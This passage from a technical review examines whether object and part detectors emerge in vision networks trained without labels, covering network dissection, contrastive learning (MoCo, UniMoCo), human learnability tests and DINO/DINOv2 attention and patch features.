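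The fair comparison is thus between the best neuron and the best template, which the neuron beat by about eight points for faces and seven for cats. The best face neuron still misclassified about 6,800 of the 37,000 pictures. Faces and distractors also came from different collections, so differences in framing or style may have helped the neuron separate them.

A control experiment gives better evidence that the neuron learned about faces. The team removed every training image in which the face-finding program detected a face, then trained the network again. The best neuron in the retrained network reached only 72.5%, slightly below the best template. The pictures that most excited the original neuron were also faces, as was an image optimized to excite it. That neuron kept responding when the team enlarged, shifted or turned a small set of faces.

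Coates, Karpathy and Ng, in *Emergence of Object-Selective Features in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, got a similar result with a much simpler method, which suggests that the result did not depend on Google's design. They cut 57 million small patches from YouTube thumbnails and learned their filters by clustering, which approximates each input with a scaled copy of a single filter. They then used labelled pictures to search the 150,000 features in the upper layer for face detectors. They scored each feature by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 100% for a detector that ranks every face above every other picture. The best scored 86%, against 77% for a linear filter trained on labelled faces. They estimate that well under 0.1% of the patches contained a well-framed face, so a detector can form for an object that is rare in the training images.

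Both studies show that object detectors can form without labels. They don't show how common such detectors are, because each reports the best neurons for a few concepts chosen in advance, and neither searched the rest of the network for other objects, such as wheels, dogs or lamps.

### Twelve label-free networks, dissected

Network dissection made it possible to examine every unit in a layer against the same list of concepts. Bau and colleagues applied it to ten self-supervised networks, and the longer paper by Zhou and colleagues raised the number to twelve. Eleven were AlexNets or close relatives, and the twelfth was based on VGG. Five of the tasks matter most for the result:

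| Task | What the network learns to do |
|---|---|
| Context prediction | Predict where one patch of a picture lies relative to another |
| Puzzles | Work out the original arrangement of a picture's shuffled tiles |
| Colorization | Restore the colours of a grey photograph |
| Tracking | Give similar outputs for patches that show the same thing at different moments in a video |
| Audio prediction | Predict the kind of sound that accompanies a video frame |

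In the last convolutional layer, these networks had many texture detectors and relatively few object detectors. The AlexNet trained on Places365 had the largest number of unique detectors. Bau and colleagues write on their project page that no self-supervised task came close to training on ImageNet or Places labels.

Some object and part detectors did form in the audio and puzzle networks, including detectors for people's heads in both. Zhou and colleagues also list head detectors in the colorization network, but this case is marginal. In slides for a talk, they show a head unit from that network with an IoU of 0.038 and a tree unit with 0.039, both just under the usual cutoff of 0.04, while a unit for banded textures reaches 0.13. In the audio network, a car unit scores 0.063 and a head unit 0.061. That car unit is much rougher than the one in the AlexNet trained on Places, which scores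 0.13.

Almost no colour detectors formed in the colorization network, although its whole task concerns colour.

### Sound as a substitute for labels

The audio network from *Ambient Sound Provides Supervision for Visual Learning* (2016) is the most informative exception because it was trained much like a classifier. Owens, Wu and colleagues (2017) describe the method in *Learning Sight from Sound*, an extended version of that work. They took 360,000 videos from Flickr, a photo- and video-sharing site, and summarised the sound around each frame in 502 numbers, such as the loudness of each frequency band. A clustering program sorted these summaries into 30 groups, and the network learned to predict the group from the frame alone. The groups work like labels, but no person named or assigned them. One group contains scenes with crowds talking, and another contains wind and water.

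Paid raters then judged all 256 units in the last convolutional layer by the 60 video frames that activated each one most strongly. They counted a unit as object-selective if at least 60% of those frames showed the same object:

| Network | Object-selective units, of 256 |
|---|---|
| Trained on Places labels | 117 |
| Trained to predict sound | 91 |
| Trained by tracking | 72 |
| Trained to predict the camera's motion | 27 |

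By this measure, the audio network had more than three quarters as many object detectors as the labelled one, a much smaller gap than the one measured by dissection. The tracking network's detectors were mostly for grass, ground and water, which are closer to textures than to objects. In the context-prediction network, many units responded to a position in the frame, such as the upper-left corner, regardless of what was there.

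These counts depend on the pictures used for testing. When the team replaced the video frames with photographs from ImageNet and SUN, a collection of scenes, the audio network's count fell from 91 to 67, and detectors for babies became much rarer. The tracking network had nearly as many on these photographs, 61. Broden contains photographs rather than video frames, so dissection may also have missed detectors for things common in home videos.

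### Units follow the task

Bau and colleagues hypothesize that units come to represent the concepts a network needs for its task. A network that predicts sound benefits from recognising people and cars because they make characteristic noises. One that solves puzzles needs information about how the parts of an object fit together. Textures may be enough for colouring a photograph, since something with the texture of grass is probably green. The hypothesis fits the earlier finding that scene classifiers have the most units for objects that help tell scenes apart.

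Owens and colleagues provide a more specific test. If the task determines the detectors, the audio network should favour objects that make distinctive sounds. One of the team marked the object categories that make such sounds. These categories accounted for 49 of the audio network's 91 detectors, compared with 26 of 117 in the Places network. Many of the 49 were for adults, babies or crowds. But the audio network was trained on home videos, which show people more often than Places does, so its training images may explain part of the difference.

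The absence of colour detectors gives the hypothesis less support than it first appears to. The colorization network receives only grey pictures, so its units cannot detect colour in the input, whatever the task. The task also requires the network to predict colours, so the hypothesis could equally have predicted units that respond wherever the correct colour is green. Network dissection also has a low ceiling on colour scores, which makes colour detectors harder to find in any network.

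In the network trained on context prediction, many units responded to position, although placing two patches of a dog correctly seems to require knowing how a dog is put together. Camera lenses separate colours slightly, by amounts that vary across the frame, so the network may have solved the task more easily by using colour fringes to locate the patches. This still fits the hypothesis if "needs" means whatever suffices to solve the task, but that makes it hard to predict which detectors a task will produce.

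The captioning ResNet that Zhou and colleagues trained formed many object detectors, as one would expect when the output has to mention the objects in the picture. It learned from COCO, a collection of photographs with five human-written captions each, and fed a second network that wrote a sentence one word at a time. Human input other than category labels can therefore also lead to object detectors. But captions name objects more directly than a label such as "kitchen" does, and the network also differed from the AlexNets in its design and its photographs, so the number of detectors it formed doesn't show how much the captions added.

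### What the 2017 comparison left uncontrolled

Several things other than labels differed between the supervised networks and the self-supervised ones:

- **Training images.** The audio network learned from 1.8 million video frames, the tracking network from video too, and the supervised networks from curated photographs. The supervised AlexNets trained on ImageNet and Places, which differ in both images and labels, also have different counts, so a change of images could account for part of the gap.
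- **Strength of the task.** Some tasks taught the networks less about objects in general. Owens and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the last convolutional layer of each network to recognise 20 kinds of object. The scores, in mean average precision, were 42.2% for tracking, 45.8% for sound and 48.3% for colorization, but 63.2% for Places labels and 65.6% for ImageNet labels.
- **Network design.** AlexNet is small, and much deeper networks have more unique detectors when trained with labels. The same may hold without labels, but one VGG-based network among twelve can't settle that. The audio network also used batch normalization, which lowers the count in supervised AlexNets.
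- **Input size.** The context-prediction network trained on patches, and the tracking and camera-motion networks on small crops. Testing them on whole pictures may not show their units at their best.

Counting single units may also miss concepts that a network represents with several units together. Owens and colleagues raise this possibility for the other self-supervised networks. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) found that weighted combinations of units outlined Broden concepts better on average than the best single units, even in an AlexNet trained with ImageNet labels. For each concept, they learned the combination and chose the single unit on one set of images, then scored both on another. For objects, performance peaked at about 16 units. The original dissection used the same images to match units with concepts and to score them, which inflates scores somewhat, but probably for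 all the networks.

In 2017, every network trained without labels was also worse at recognising objects than the networks trained with them. Zhou and colleagues found that networks with more unique object detectors tended to have more useful features for other image collections, with the supervised and self-supervised networks in two separate clusters. The shortage of object detectors could come from the lack of labels or from training methods that taught little about objects, and comparing these networks can't show which. The result in favour of labels applies to the self-supervised methods of that time. Researchers later trained contrastive networks with the same ImageNet photographs and ResNet designs as networks trained with labels, which removed two of the largest differences between the two groups.

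## One network and one image set, with labels added in steps

Dai, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *UniMoCo*, trained five versions of a ResNet-50 on the 1.28 million photographs of ImageNet, with labels for 0%, 10%, 30%, 60% or 100% of them. They dissected all five and an ordinary ImageNet classifier. In the 2017 comparison, the images and the training methods had varied along with the labels.

### How contrastive learning works

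Contrastive learning trains a network to match two altered copies of one photograph and to tell them apart from copies of other photographs. *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a contrastive method called MoCo. *UniMoCo* builds on the stronger second version of MoCo, from *Improved Baselines with Momentum Contrastive Learning* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2020).

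At each step, a program makes two copies of a photograph and alters each at random. *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (Wang and Isola, 2020) lists MoCo v2's alterations as cropping and resizing, mirroring, shifting the colours, converting to grey and blurring. The network turns one copy into a list of numbers called the query. A second network, whose weights are a slow moving average of the first network's, turns the other copy into a list called the key. A queue stores the keys of the 65,536 most recent photographs, so the program can compare each query with many other photographs without processing them again.

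The program scales every list to length 1 and measures the similarity of a query and a key by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. Identical lists give 1. Dividing by a constant called the temperature, 0.2 here, gives the score s. Training then minimizes

L = log(1 + Σ exp(s⁻ − s⁺))

where s⁺ is the query's score with its own other copy, the positive, and the sum runs over its scores s⁻ with the entries in the queue, the negatives. The loss approaches zero when the query is far more similar to its own copy than to anything in the queue.

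Colour is an unreliable clue, because the program changes it. One copy may show a beagle's head and the other its flank, so a network that has learned what beagles look like can match them more easily. But the loss contains no information about which photographs show the same kind of thing. ImageNet has 1,000 categories of roughly equal size, so a full queue holds about 65 other beagles, and training pushes the query away from all of them.

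*Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why categories might emerge without labels. It treats supervised training as moving each image towards a prototype of its class, approximates that objective using only unlabelled images and their altered copies, and gets a loss close to the contrastive one. The derivation concerns the network's output as a whole, so it yields no prediction about single units.

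### What a label adds

In *UniMoCo*, a label adds positives. The program keeps a second queue with the label of each stored photograph. If the query has the label "beagle", every photograph in the queue labelled "beagle" becomes a positive. Unlabelled photographs always count as negatives. The loss compares every positive with every negative:

L = log(1 + Σ⁺ Σ⁻ exp(s⁻ − s⁺))

With no labels, a query's only positive is its own copy, and the formula is the same as MoCo's. With all the labels, a query also has about 65 positives in the queue. With 10% of the labels, a labelled query has six or seven. The labels are used only to group photographs, so the network never has to output a class name such as "beagle".

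Suppose the query is a beagle and the queue holds just four photographs. The similarities in this example are invented:

| Compared with the query | Similarity | Score s | No labels | Query and beagle A labelled | All labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own other copy | 0.8 | 4.0 | positive | positive | positive |
| Beagle A | 0.5 | 2.5 | negative | positive | positive |
| Beagle B | 0.5 | 2.5 | negative | negative | positive |
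| Cat | 0.3 | 1.5 | negative | negative | negative |
| Truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | negative | negative | negative |
| Loss | | | 0.44 | 1.02 | 0.69 |

Without labels, the sum inside the logarithm is about 0.55, and the two beagles contribute 0.45 of it, so training mostly pushes the query away from other beagles. With all labels, training pulls both beagles closer and pushes the cat and the truck away. With 10% of the labels, the largest term in the sum compares beagle B with beagle A. Training pulls one beagle towards the query and pushes the other away, although they are equally similar to it. Most of the training signal from the unlabelled case therefore remains, including the pressure to separate photographs of the same kind of thing.

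*Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues, 2020) had already put labels into a contrastive loss by using photographs with the same label as positives, but its two formulas also make the positives compete with one another. Dai and colleagues trained a network with each formula for 200 epochs, or passes through the images. A classifier on top of the network reached 74.6% accuracy with their formula and 73.4% and 72.4% with the two earlier ones.

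### What the dissection found

Besides dissecting the networks, Dai and colleagues compared them on two tasks. They trained a linear classifier on each network's frozen output to recognise ImageNet's categories, and they trained each network further to locate objects in COCO photographs, scoring the detections by average precision.

| Training | Labels used | ImageNet accuracy | COCO average precision |
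|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 0% | 71.1% | 39.0 |
| Contrastive | 10% | 72.0% | 39.3 |
| Contrastive | 30% | 75.1% | 39.6 |
| Contrastive | 60% | 76.2% | 39.8 |
| Contrastive | 100% | 76.4% | 39.6 |
| Ordinary classifier | 100% | 76.5% | 38.2 |

The ordinary classifier was trained with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which is low when the network gives the correct label a high probability. Labels improve recognition a good deal, with most of the gain coming by the time 60% of them are in use, but they make little difference to locating objects.

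The team dissected conv5, the last convolutional stage, whose output has 2,048 units. The number of unique detectors showed no clear trend as labels increased, and the network with 10% of the labels had the most. The total number of detectors rose consistently with the share of labels. However, the network trained without labels had more total detectors than the cross-entropy classifier trained with all of them. The counts appear only in a figure, and the text gives only the order of the networks.

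Dai and colleagues conclude that "supervision labels are not critical to network interpretability". The unique counts fit that conclusion better than the totals do.

### Why the two counts disagree

The total can rise while the unique count stays flat if the extra detectors match concepts that other units already match. ImageNet's labels could well have this effect, because they separate dog breeds that Broden treats as one concept. Many dog units would help a network group beagles together and separate them from terriers. The ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet showed a similar pattern compared with the one trained on Places. *UniMoCo* doesn't report which concepts gained units, so this explanation of its results remains a guess.

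Dai and colleagues suggest a different explanation, which is that dissection names each unit for its best match alone. A unit that matches "dog" at 0.08 and "cat" at 0.06 counts as a dog detector, and "cat" may disappear from the list. Losing concepts this way would lower the unique count in every network, but it could hide a trend only if such units became more common as labels increased, which the team didn't test.

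The number of unique concepts may also be close to its limit. Extra units added few new concepts to the widest AlexNets that Zhou and colleagues tested, and a ResNet layer with 2,048 units may likewise already match most of the Broden concepts it can, whether or not it was trained with labels.

Judging by the number of unique concepts detected, a network can acquire its range of nameable concepts without labels, though labels increase the total number of units that detect such concepts. Both counts include textures, which made up many of the detectors in the self-supervised networks of 2017, so a high total without labels doesn't necessarily mean many object detectors.

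### Testing the inference

The five contrastive networks can be compared fairly directly because they share the same design, images and training settings, which are those of MoCo v2 (800 epochs, with batches of 256 photographs). For the network without labels, Dai and colleagues reused MoCo v2's published accuracy instead of training it again, reasoning that the two are identical in theory.

They report no repeated runs of the dissection. If labels had no effect, the totals for the five networks would rise in order of their number of labels by chance only once in 120 times, so the rise is probably real. The peak in unique detectors at 10% is much weaker evidence of an effect, because one of the five networks had to have the most.

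The comparison with the cross-entropy classifier is less controlled. Dai and colleagues don't describe how long that network trained or how its training images were altered. Its three scores for locating objects in another image set, PASCAL VOC, are 81.3, 53.5 and 58.8, the same as those He and colleagues reported for their supervised baseline in 2019. Dai and colleagues probably copied the scores, and may have taken the network from elsewhere too. Supervised ResNet-50s of the time typically trained for about 90 epochs, with cropping and mirroring but no blurring or conversion to grey. The two networks may therefore differ in loss, image alterations and training time as well as in labels.

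The contrastive network trained with all the labels has the most detectors, the contrastive network trained with none has fewer, and the cross-entropy classifier, also trained with all the labels, has fewer still. Switching from cross-entropy to contrastive training therefore changed the total more than adding every label to contrastive training did. If these single runs are typical, the training recipe affects this count more than the labels do. It isn't clear which part of the recipe is responsible.

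No replication appears to have been published. On their code page, Dai and colleagues provide the training script but describe the trained networks as "coming soon", so anyone repeating the dissection may first have to train the networks. Even a successful replication would not show what a network learns from images that people had not selected, because the network trained without labels still learned from photographs that people had collected category by category.

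### Can people learn the groups a network forms?

Two studies from Oxford look at which photographs a network treats as similar, so they do not need Broden's outlines or a choice of single units. In *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020) tested whether people can learn from examples how a network groups photographs. They used two ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet without labels, one with the first version of MoCo and one with SeLa, which sorts photographs into groups and trains the network to predict each photograph's group. SeLa produces 3,000 groups itself, and the team made 3,000 for MoCo by clustering the network's outputs. Rotating the units would not change MoCo's clusters, because a rotation preserves the distances between photographs.

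Participants on Mechanical Turk saw ten photographs from a group and chose which of two new ones belonged with them, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The team sorted the groups by purity, which measures how closely a group matches ImageNet's labels. Purity is 1 if every photograph has the same label, about 0.67 if ten labels are equally common, and 0.33 if a hundred are. The team tested ten groups in each range of purity and collected 600 answers per range.

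| Purity of MoCo's groups | Other photograph chosen at random | Other photograph from the most similar group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 89.8% | 56.8% |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 96.5% | 62.5% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 100.0% | 63.5% |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 99.2% | 74.8% |

For 20 of ImageNet's categories, people were right 99.0% of the time when the other photograph was random. At most levels of purity, MoCo's groups, including many that don't match any one label, are therefore about as easy to learn as human categories. SeLa's results were similar, except that people scored only 71.8% on its least pure groups. Some impure groups contain blurry or grainy pictures, which people can recognise as a group although the pictures don't share an object.

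The low scores in the last column are probably due to the division into 3,000 groups, three times the number of ImageNet labels. A network may split one natural group into several that look alike. But Laina and colleagues did not run the harder test on ImageNet's categories, so it's unclear how well people would separate two similar breeds of dog.

The team then replaced the ten examples with a short description written by a person. Accuracy with MoCo's groups ranged from 78.3% for the least pure to 98.5% for the purest, compared with 95.6% for ImageNet categories described by their names. Some groups are more specific than any ImageNet label. For example, SeLa separated indoor volleyball from beach volleyball, and portraits of snow leopards from pictures of the whole animal.

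The groups from SeLa and MoCo also agreed more with each other than with ImageNet's labels. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, they scored 44.0 with each other, while SeLa scored 40.7 with the labels and MoCo scored 37.3. The two methods thus found partly the same structure without labels. Their agreement with each other may be higher partly because both have 3,000 groups, while ImageNet has 1,000 categories.

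### Which concepts explain the groups?

Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022), in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, replaced the participants with a calculation that could cover many networks. They clustered each network's outputs for ImageNet's training images into 1,000 groups. They described every photograph with a long list of concepts, taken from ImageNet's labels and other networks' predictions of objects, scenes, materials, textures and photographic style. They then trained a linear model to predict a photograph's group from its concepts. This reverses ordinary probing, which predicts concepts from a network's output.

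The score is based on mutual information:

I = H(group) − H(group | concepts)

H(group) is the uncertainty about which group a photograph is in, and H(group | concepts) is the uncertainty that remains once its concepts are known. With four groups of equal size, H(group) is 2 bits. If the concepts always narrow the choice to two equally likely groups, 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so the concepts provide 1 bit of information about the group. The method also counts combinations of concepts, such as a group of red apples in a network that has no separate group for red things.

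On a normalised scale, the supervised ResNet-50 scored 83.2. The best label-free ResNet-50, trained with OBoW, scored 71.5, and one trained with MoCo v2 for 800 epochs scored 69.0. The gap was similar among vision transformers, where the supervised network scored 94.4 and the best label-free one scored 81.5.

These results favour labels more clearly than *UniMoCo* does, but the test gives supervised networks an advantage. Its concepts include ImageNet's labels, which the supervised network had learned to predict. A network that grouped photographs just as sensibly by other criteria would score lower.

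Laina and colleagues also measured how much the other concepts add to ImageNet's labels for successive versions of MoCo:

| Network | Score with ImageNet labels alone | Adding objects | Adding scenes | Adding materials | Adding textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v1 | 47.7 | +2.7 | +2.9 | +2.9 | +1.0 |
| MoCo v2 | 57.4 | +2.4 | +2.1 | +2.0 | +0.4 |
| MoCo v3 | 67.7 | +1.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.4 |

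As the label-free method improved, its groups came closer to ImageNet's labels, which it had never used, and depended less on scenes and textures. In the older networks, context explains some groups that labels can't. For example, MoCo v2 had two groups of French horn photographs, and the concept "person" helped tell them apart.

The groups also depend on how ImageNet's photographs usually look. When the team applied the linear models to ObjectNet, a collection designed to reduce the biases of ordinary photographs, their accuracy at predicting MoCo v2's groups fell from 40.3% to 12.7%. Other label-free networks had similar drops. The team didn't run this test on a supervised network, so the results don't show that the lack of labels caused the drop.

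### Where the two kinds of training diverge

These studies examined only the end of the network. *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?* (Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues, 2021) compared ResNet-50s at every stage. Three networks trained with labels and three with SimCLR, a contrastive method that takes its negatives from the current batch instead of a queue. All six used the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which are tiny pictures in ten categories. The SimCLR networks trained for 1,300 epochs with strong alterations to the images, and the supervised ones for 300 epochs with milder alterations.

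To compare two layers, the team used centred kernel alignment, or CKA. For each layer, they computed a table of how similar its responses are for every pair of the 10,000 test images. With the two tables called K and L, the measure is

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

HSIC centres two tables, multiplies their matching entries and adds up the products. The result is 1 when two layers have the same pattern of similarities between images, whatever the scale of their responses. Rotating the units changes neither this result nor the clustering of MoCo's outputs.

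A ResNet-50 has 16 blocks in four groups, and each block adds a correction to the result so far. Apart from the earliest layers, the corrections differed a lot between the two kinds of training, but the accumulated results were similar through most of the network. The accumulated results diverged quickly in the last group of blocks, where those of the supervised networks became much more like the ten category labels. Only the SimCLR networks became much less sensitive to the alterations there.

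The SimCLR networks still learned a good deal about the categories. In both kinds of network, a linear classifier recognised the categories better from each successive layer. Grigg and colleagues conclude that the contrastive networks perform well because their intermediate layers are similar to those of supervised networks, not because their final layers are.

Dai and colleagues dissected conv5, the last group of blocks, so their counts come from the part of the network where the training objective probably has the most influence. Part detectors may be more alike across the networks in earlier stages, since in the VGG-16 trained on Places the number of part detectors peaked before the last layer. CKA can't confirm this, because two layers can represent the same images as similar and still divide the information differently among their units. Dissecting the intermediate layers of *UniMoCo*'s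 five networks would test it directly.

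## DINO: attention and patch features that pick out objects and parts

The detector counts so far come from convolutional networks. For vision transformers, the best-known evidence that networks learn to pick out objects without labels comes from attention. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) trained transformers on ImageNet without its labels and found that attention maps in the last layer outlined the objects in a picture. They called the method DINO, for self-distillation with no labels. Distillation usually means training a small network to copy a larger one, but in DINO a network learns to copy an average of its own earlier versions.

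### How DINO trains a network

A vision transformer has one list of numbers for each image patch, plus an extra list, the class token, that collects information from the whole image. Despite its name, the class token has no connection to any label in DINO. A small network called the projection head turns it into 65,536 scores, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Nobody assigns meanings to these outputs, which work like categories that the network forms during training.

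At each step, a program cuts several crops from a photograph and alters their colours and sharpness. Two global crops, 224 pixels wide, typically cover more than half of the photograph. Up to ten local crops, 96 pixels wide, cover smaller areas. A student network processes all the crops, and a teacher network of the same design processes only the global ones. Training minimizes

L = Σₓ Σₓ′ H(Pₜ(x), Pₛ(x′)), with H(a, b) = −Σₖ aₖ log bₖ

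Here x runs over the two global crops, x′ runs over all the crops except x, and Pₜ and Pₛ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. With ten local crops, each photograph gives 22 comparisons. The loss is low when the student's output for a crop of a beagle's ear matches the teacher's output for a crop showing most of the beagle.

The algorithm adjusts only the student's weights θₛ to reduce the loss. After each step, the program updates the teacher's weights by

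θₜ ← λθₜ + (1 − λ)θₛ

where λ rises from 0.996 to 1 during training. The teacher is therefore a slow moving average of the student, like the second network in MoCo. Caron and colleagues found that the teacher recognised images better than the student throughout training, probably because averaging over many steps works like combining many networks.

Both networks could make the loss small by giving the same output for every image, a failure known as collapse. MoCo avoids it by pushing apart its outputs for different photographs. DINO's loss has no such term, so it doesn't directly separate one beagle from another. DINO prevents collapse by changing the teacher's scores in two ways. Centering subtracts the running average of each score over recent images. Sharpening divides the scores by a small temperature, which rises from 0.04 to 0.07 early in training, while the student's temperature is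 0.1.

Suppose there were only three outputs and the teacher's scores for a photograph were 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. At the student's temperature of 0.1, the probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At the teacher's temperature of 0.04, they would be 0.92, 0.08 and 0.01, which is a much more definite target. But if the average scores over recent images were 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the first output would be high on average, not just for this photograph. Subtracting the averages leaves 0, 0.1 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.07, 0.86 and 0.07, so the target reflects how this photograph differs from the others.

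Centering stops one output from dominating for every image but pushes all outputs toward equal probabilities, and sharpening has the opposite effects. Training collapsed when Caron and colleagues left out either one.

DINO produces a good general-purpose network. A linear classifier on the frozen output of the small transformer, ViT-S, reached 77.0% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 79.8% for the same design trained with labels.

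### Masks from the attention maps

In each attention layer, the transformer computes three shorter lists of numbers for every patch and for the class token: a query, a key and a value. These keys are unrelated to MoCo's. The more closely one token's query matches another's key, the more of the other's value it takes in. Each layer does this several times in parallel with different learned weights, and each copy is called a head. ViT-S has six heads per layer. For each head, the class token's attention weights on the patches form a map of where in the image it draws information from. The map is 14 by 14 for patches of 16 pixels.

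In DINO's last layer, the attention maps often follow the outline of the main object. Different heads attend to different regions, including small objects such as a flag and partly hidden ones such as bushes.

Caron and colleagues scored the attention maps on the validation photographs of PASCAL VOC 2012, in which people have outlined the objects. They took the class token's map from a head in the last layer and kept the patches with the most attention until these held 60% of the total. If five patches held 40%, 25%, 15%, 10% and 10% of the attention, the mask would consist of the first two. The score is the Jaccard index, or IoU, between the mask and the annotated objects, and they reported the score of each network's best head. They give the share as 60% in one place and 80% in another, with identical scores, so one of the two is probably a mistake.

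| How the ViT-S was trained | Mask score |
|---|---|
| Not at all (random weights) | 22.0 |
| ImageNet labels | 27.3 |
| DINO | 45.9 |
| DINO without the local crops | 45.1 |
| MoCo v2 | 46.3 |
| SwAV | 46.8 |
| BYOL | 47.8 |

Random weights score 22.0 because objects fill much of many photographs, so an arbitrary mask overlaps them. Choosing the best of six heads also raises the score a little. Training with labels adds only 5 points to the score for random weights, while DINO adds 24. Smaller patches of 8 pixels give finer maps but similar scores: 21.8 for random weights, 23.7 for the supervised network and 44.7 for DINO.

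These numbers are not comparable to the much lower IoUs of 0.04 to 0.3 in network dissection. A dissected unit has to highlight the same concept across a whole collection of images, using only 0.5% of its positions, whereas an attention mask can cover a dog in one photograph and a bus in the next.

### Which ingredients produce the masks

The last three rows of the table show that the masks don't depend on DINO's particular training method. MoCo v2, BYOL and SwAV all score slightly higher than DINO. MoCo v2 uses negatives. BYOL trains a student with a squared error to predict an averaged teacher's output, without centering or sharpening. SwAV sorts images into groups and predicts the group of one crop from another, without an averaged teacher. The local crops hardly matter either, since removing them lowered the score by less than one point.

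The same ingredients matter a great deal for recognising images. Caron and colleagues measured this by giving each test image the label most common among its nearest neighbours in the training set:

| Version of DINO, after 300 epochs | Nearest-neighbour accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard | 72.8% |
| Without local crops | 67.9% |
| Squared error in place of cross-entropy | 52.6% |
| Copy of the student in place of an averaged teacher | 0.1% |

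The last figure is chance level for 1,000 categories. These ablations are weak evidence about the masks, because MoCo v2, SwAV and BYOL recognised images less well than DINO but outlined objects at least as well.

All four label-free methods match altered copies of the same photograph. A possible explanation is that two crops of an ImageNet photograph share its main object more often than anything else, so attending to that object helps to match them. The team didn't test this, for example by training without crops or on photographs that have no main object.

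The supervised transformer's patch features track objects almost as well as DINO's, despite the low score of its attention masks. Caron and colleagues tested the patch features on video, carrying the outlines of objects from frame to frame by matching each patch with the most similar patches in earlier frames, with no further training. With 8-pixel patches, DINO scored 69.9 and the supervised network 66.0, a gap of 4 points compared with 21 for the masks. Labels therefore seem to affect which patches the class token attends to more than whether patches of the same object resemble one another. This may be because a classifier can name a picture from a telling detail or the background alone.

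The attention maps are also a crude way to find objects, even in DINO. Siméoni, Zablocki and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Object Localization in the Era of Self-Supervised ViTs*, point out that the heads focus on different regions, that the maps are noisy in complicated scenes, and that someone has to choose a head. The keys of the last layer work better. If a program picks a patch on an object and marks all patches with similar keys, the marked area tends to cover the object. In over 75% of PASCAL VOC 2007 images, recent methods built on such features draw a box whose IoU with an annotated box is above 0.5. Some of these methods add a round of training on their own rough masks.

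### From objects to parts

A mask separates an object from its background but doesn't divide the object into parts such as a head, legs and a tail. Amir, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021), in *Deep ViT Features as Dense Visual Descriptors*, looked for such parts in the patch features. They compared DINO with a transformer of the same design trained on the same photographs with labels. They took ten pictures from each of five animal categories, computed the last layer's key for every patch, and plotted the keys with similar ones close together.

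DINO's keys grouped mainly by part, so the head of one animal lay near the heads of others. The supervised network's keys grouped mostly by species, whatever the part. This fits Grigg and colleagues' finding that labels make the last layers of a network resemble the categories. Learning to predict a label such as "cat" doesn't require a network to keep a cat's ear distinct from its leg. The comparison controls for network design and photographs better than most, but it rests on a plot of 50 pictures, with no numerical score.

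Amir and colleagues turned the observation into a method for finding parts without further training:

1. Collect the keys of all patches in a set of pictures and sort them into clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups lists lying close together.
2. Average the class token's attention over each cluster's patches in each picture, and keep the clusters that score highly in enough of the pictures. These are the foreground.
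3. Cluster the foreground patches again. Each new cluster is a part.
4. Adjust the edges of the parts to follow the colours in the picture.

The method can work with as few as two pictures. It found matching tyres, spokes, frames and saddles in pictures of a bicycle and a unicycle. It also matched parts between a cat and a tiger, and within pairs of pictures of cartoon characters. But a person has to decide how many parts to look for, and the clusters have no names.

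Keys from early layers mostly reflect a patch's position in the picture, and in later layers information about what the patch shows gradually replaces position. To match exact points between two animals, Amir and colleagues used middle layers, because knowing that a patch shows a tail isn't enough to tell which end of the tail it is.

### What DINOv2 added

DINO's loss applies only to the class token, so nothing trains the patch features directly. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) added a second loss that trains them, taken from an earlier method called iBOT. Training hides some patches from the student but not from the teacher, and at each hidden position the student has to predict the probabilities that the teacher gives for that patch. If the hidden patch shows a horse's knee, the student has to predict the teacher's output for the knee from the rest of the picture, which plausibly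 favours features that represent parts.

To test the patch loss, Oquab and colleagues trained a linear classifier to name the object at each patch in ADE20K, a dataset of fully outlined scenes. It reached a mean IoU of 47.1 on features trained with the patch loss and 44.2 on features trained without it. The patch loss raised accuracy on ImageNet, where the task is to classify whole images, only from 85.3% to 85.8%.

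DINOv2 also has separate projection heads for the two losses. It replaces centering with the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm, which rescales the teacher's probabilities so that each batch of images spreads evenly over the outputs. Another term, called KoLeo, keeps images from crowding together:

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ log dᵢ

where dᵢ is the distance from image i's features to the nearest other image in the batch. Halving that distance adds 0.69 to the image's term. KoLeo improved the retrieval of landmark photographs from 55.6 to 63.9 but did nothing for naming patches. Training ends with a short phase on larger pictures, 518 pixels wide, because small objects disappear at low resolution.

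The largest DINOv2 network has 1.1 billion parameters and was trained on 142 million images, which a program selected from the web for their similarity to images in curated collections. Despite these additions, *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (Scardecchia, 2025) identifies crops of several sizes and the averaged teacher as the core ideas.

The best-known pictures from DINOv2 come from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of feature values that vary most across patches. Oquab and colleagues applied it to the patches of several related images together. They used the leading combination to remove the background and displayed the first three as colour channels. Matching parts get the same colour in different images, despite changes of pose and style, and even across different kinds of object. The team chose which pictures to publish, so they show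 that such matches occur but not how often.

### Patches that lose their content

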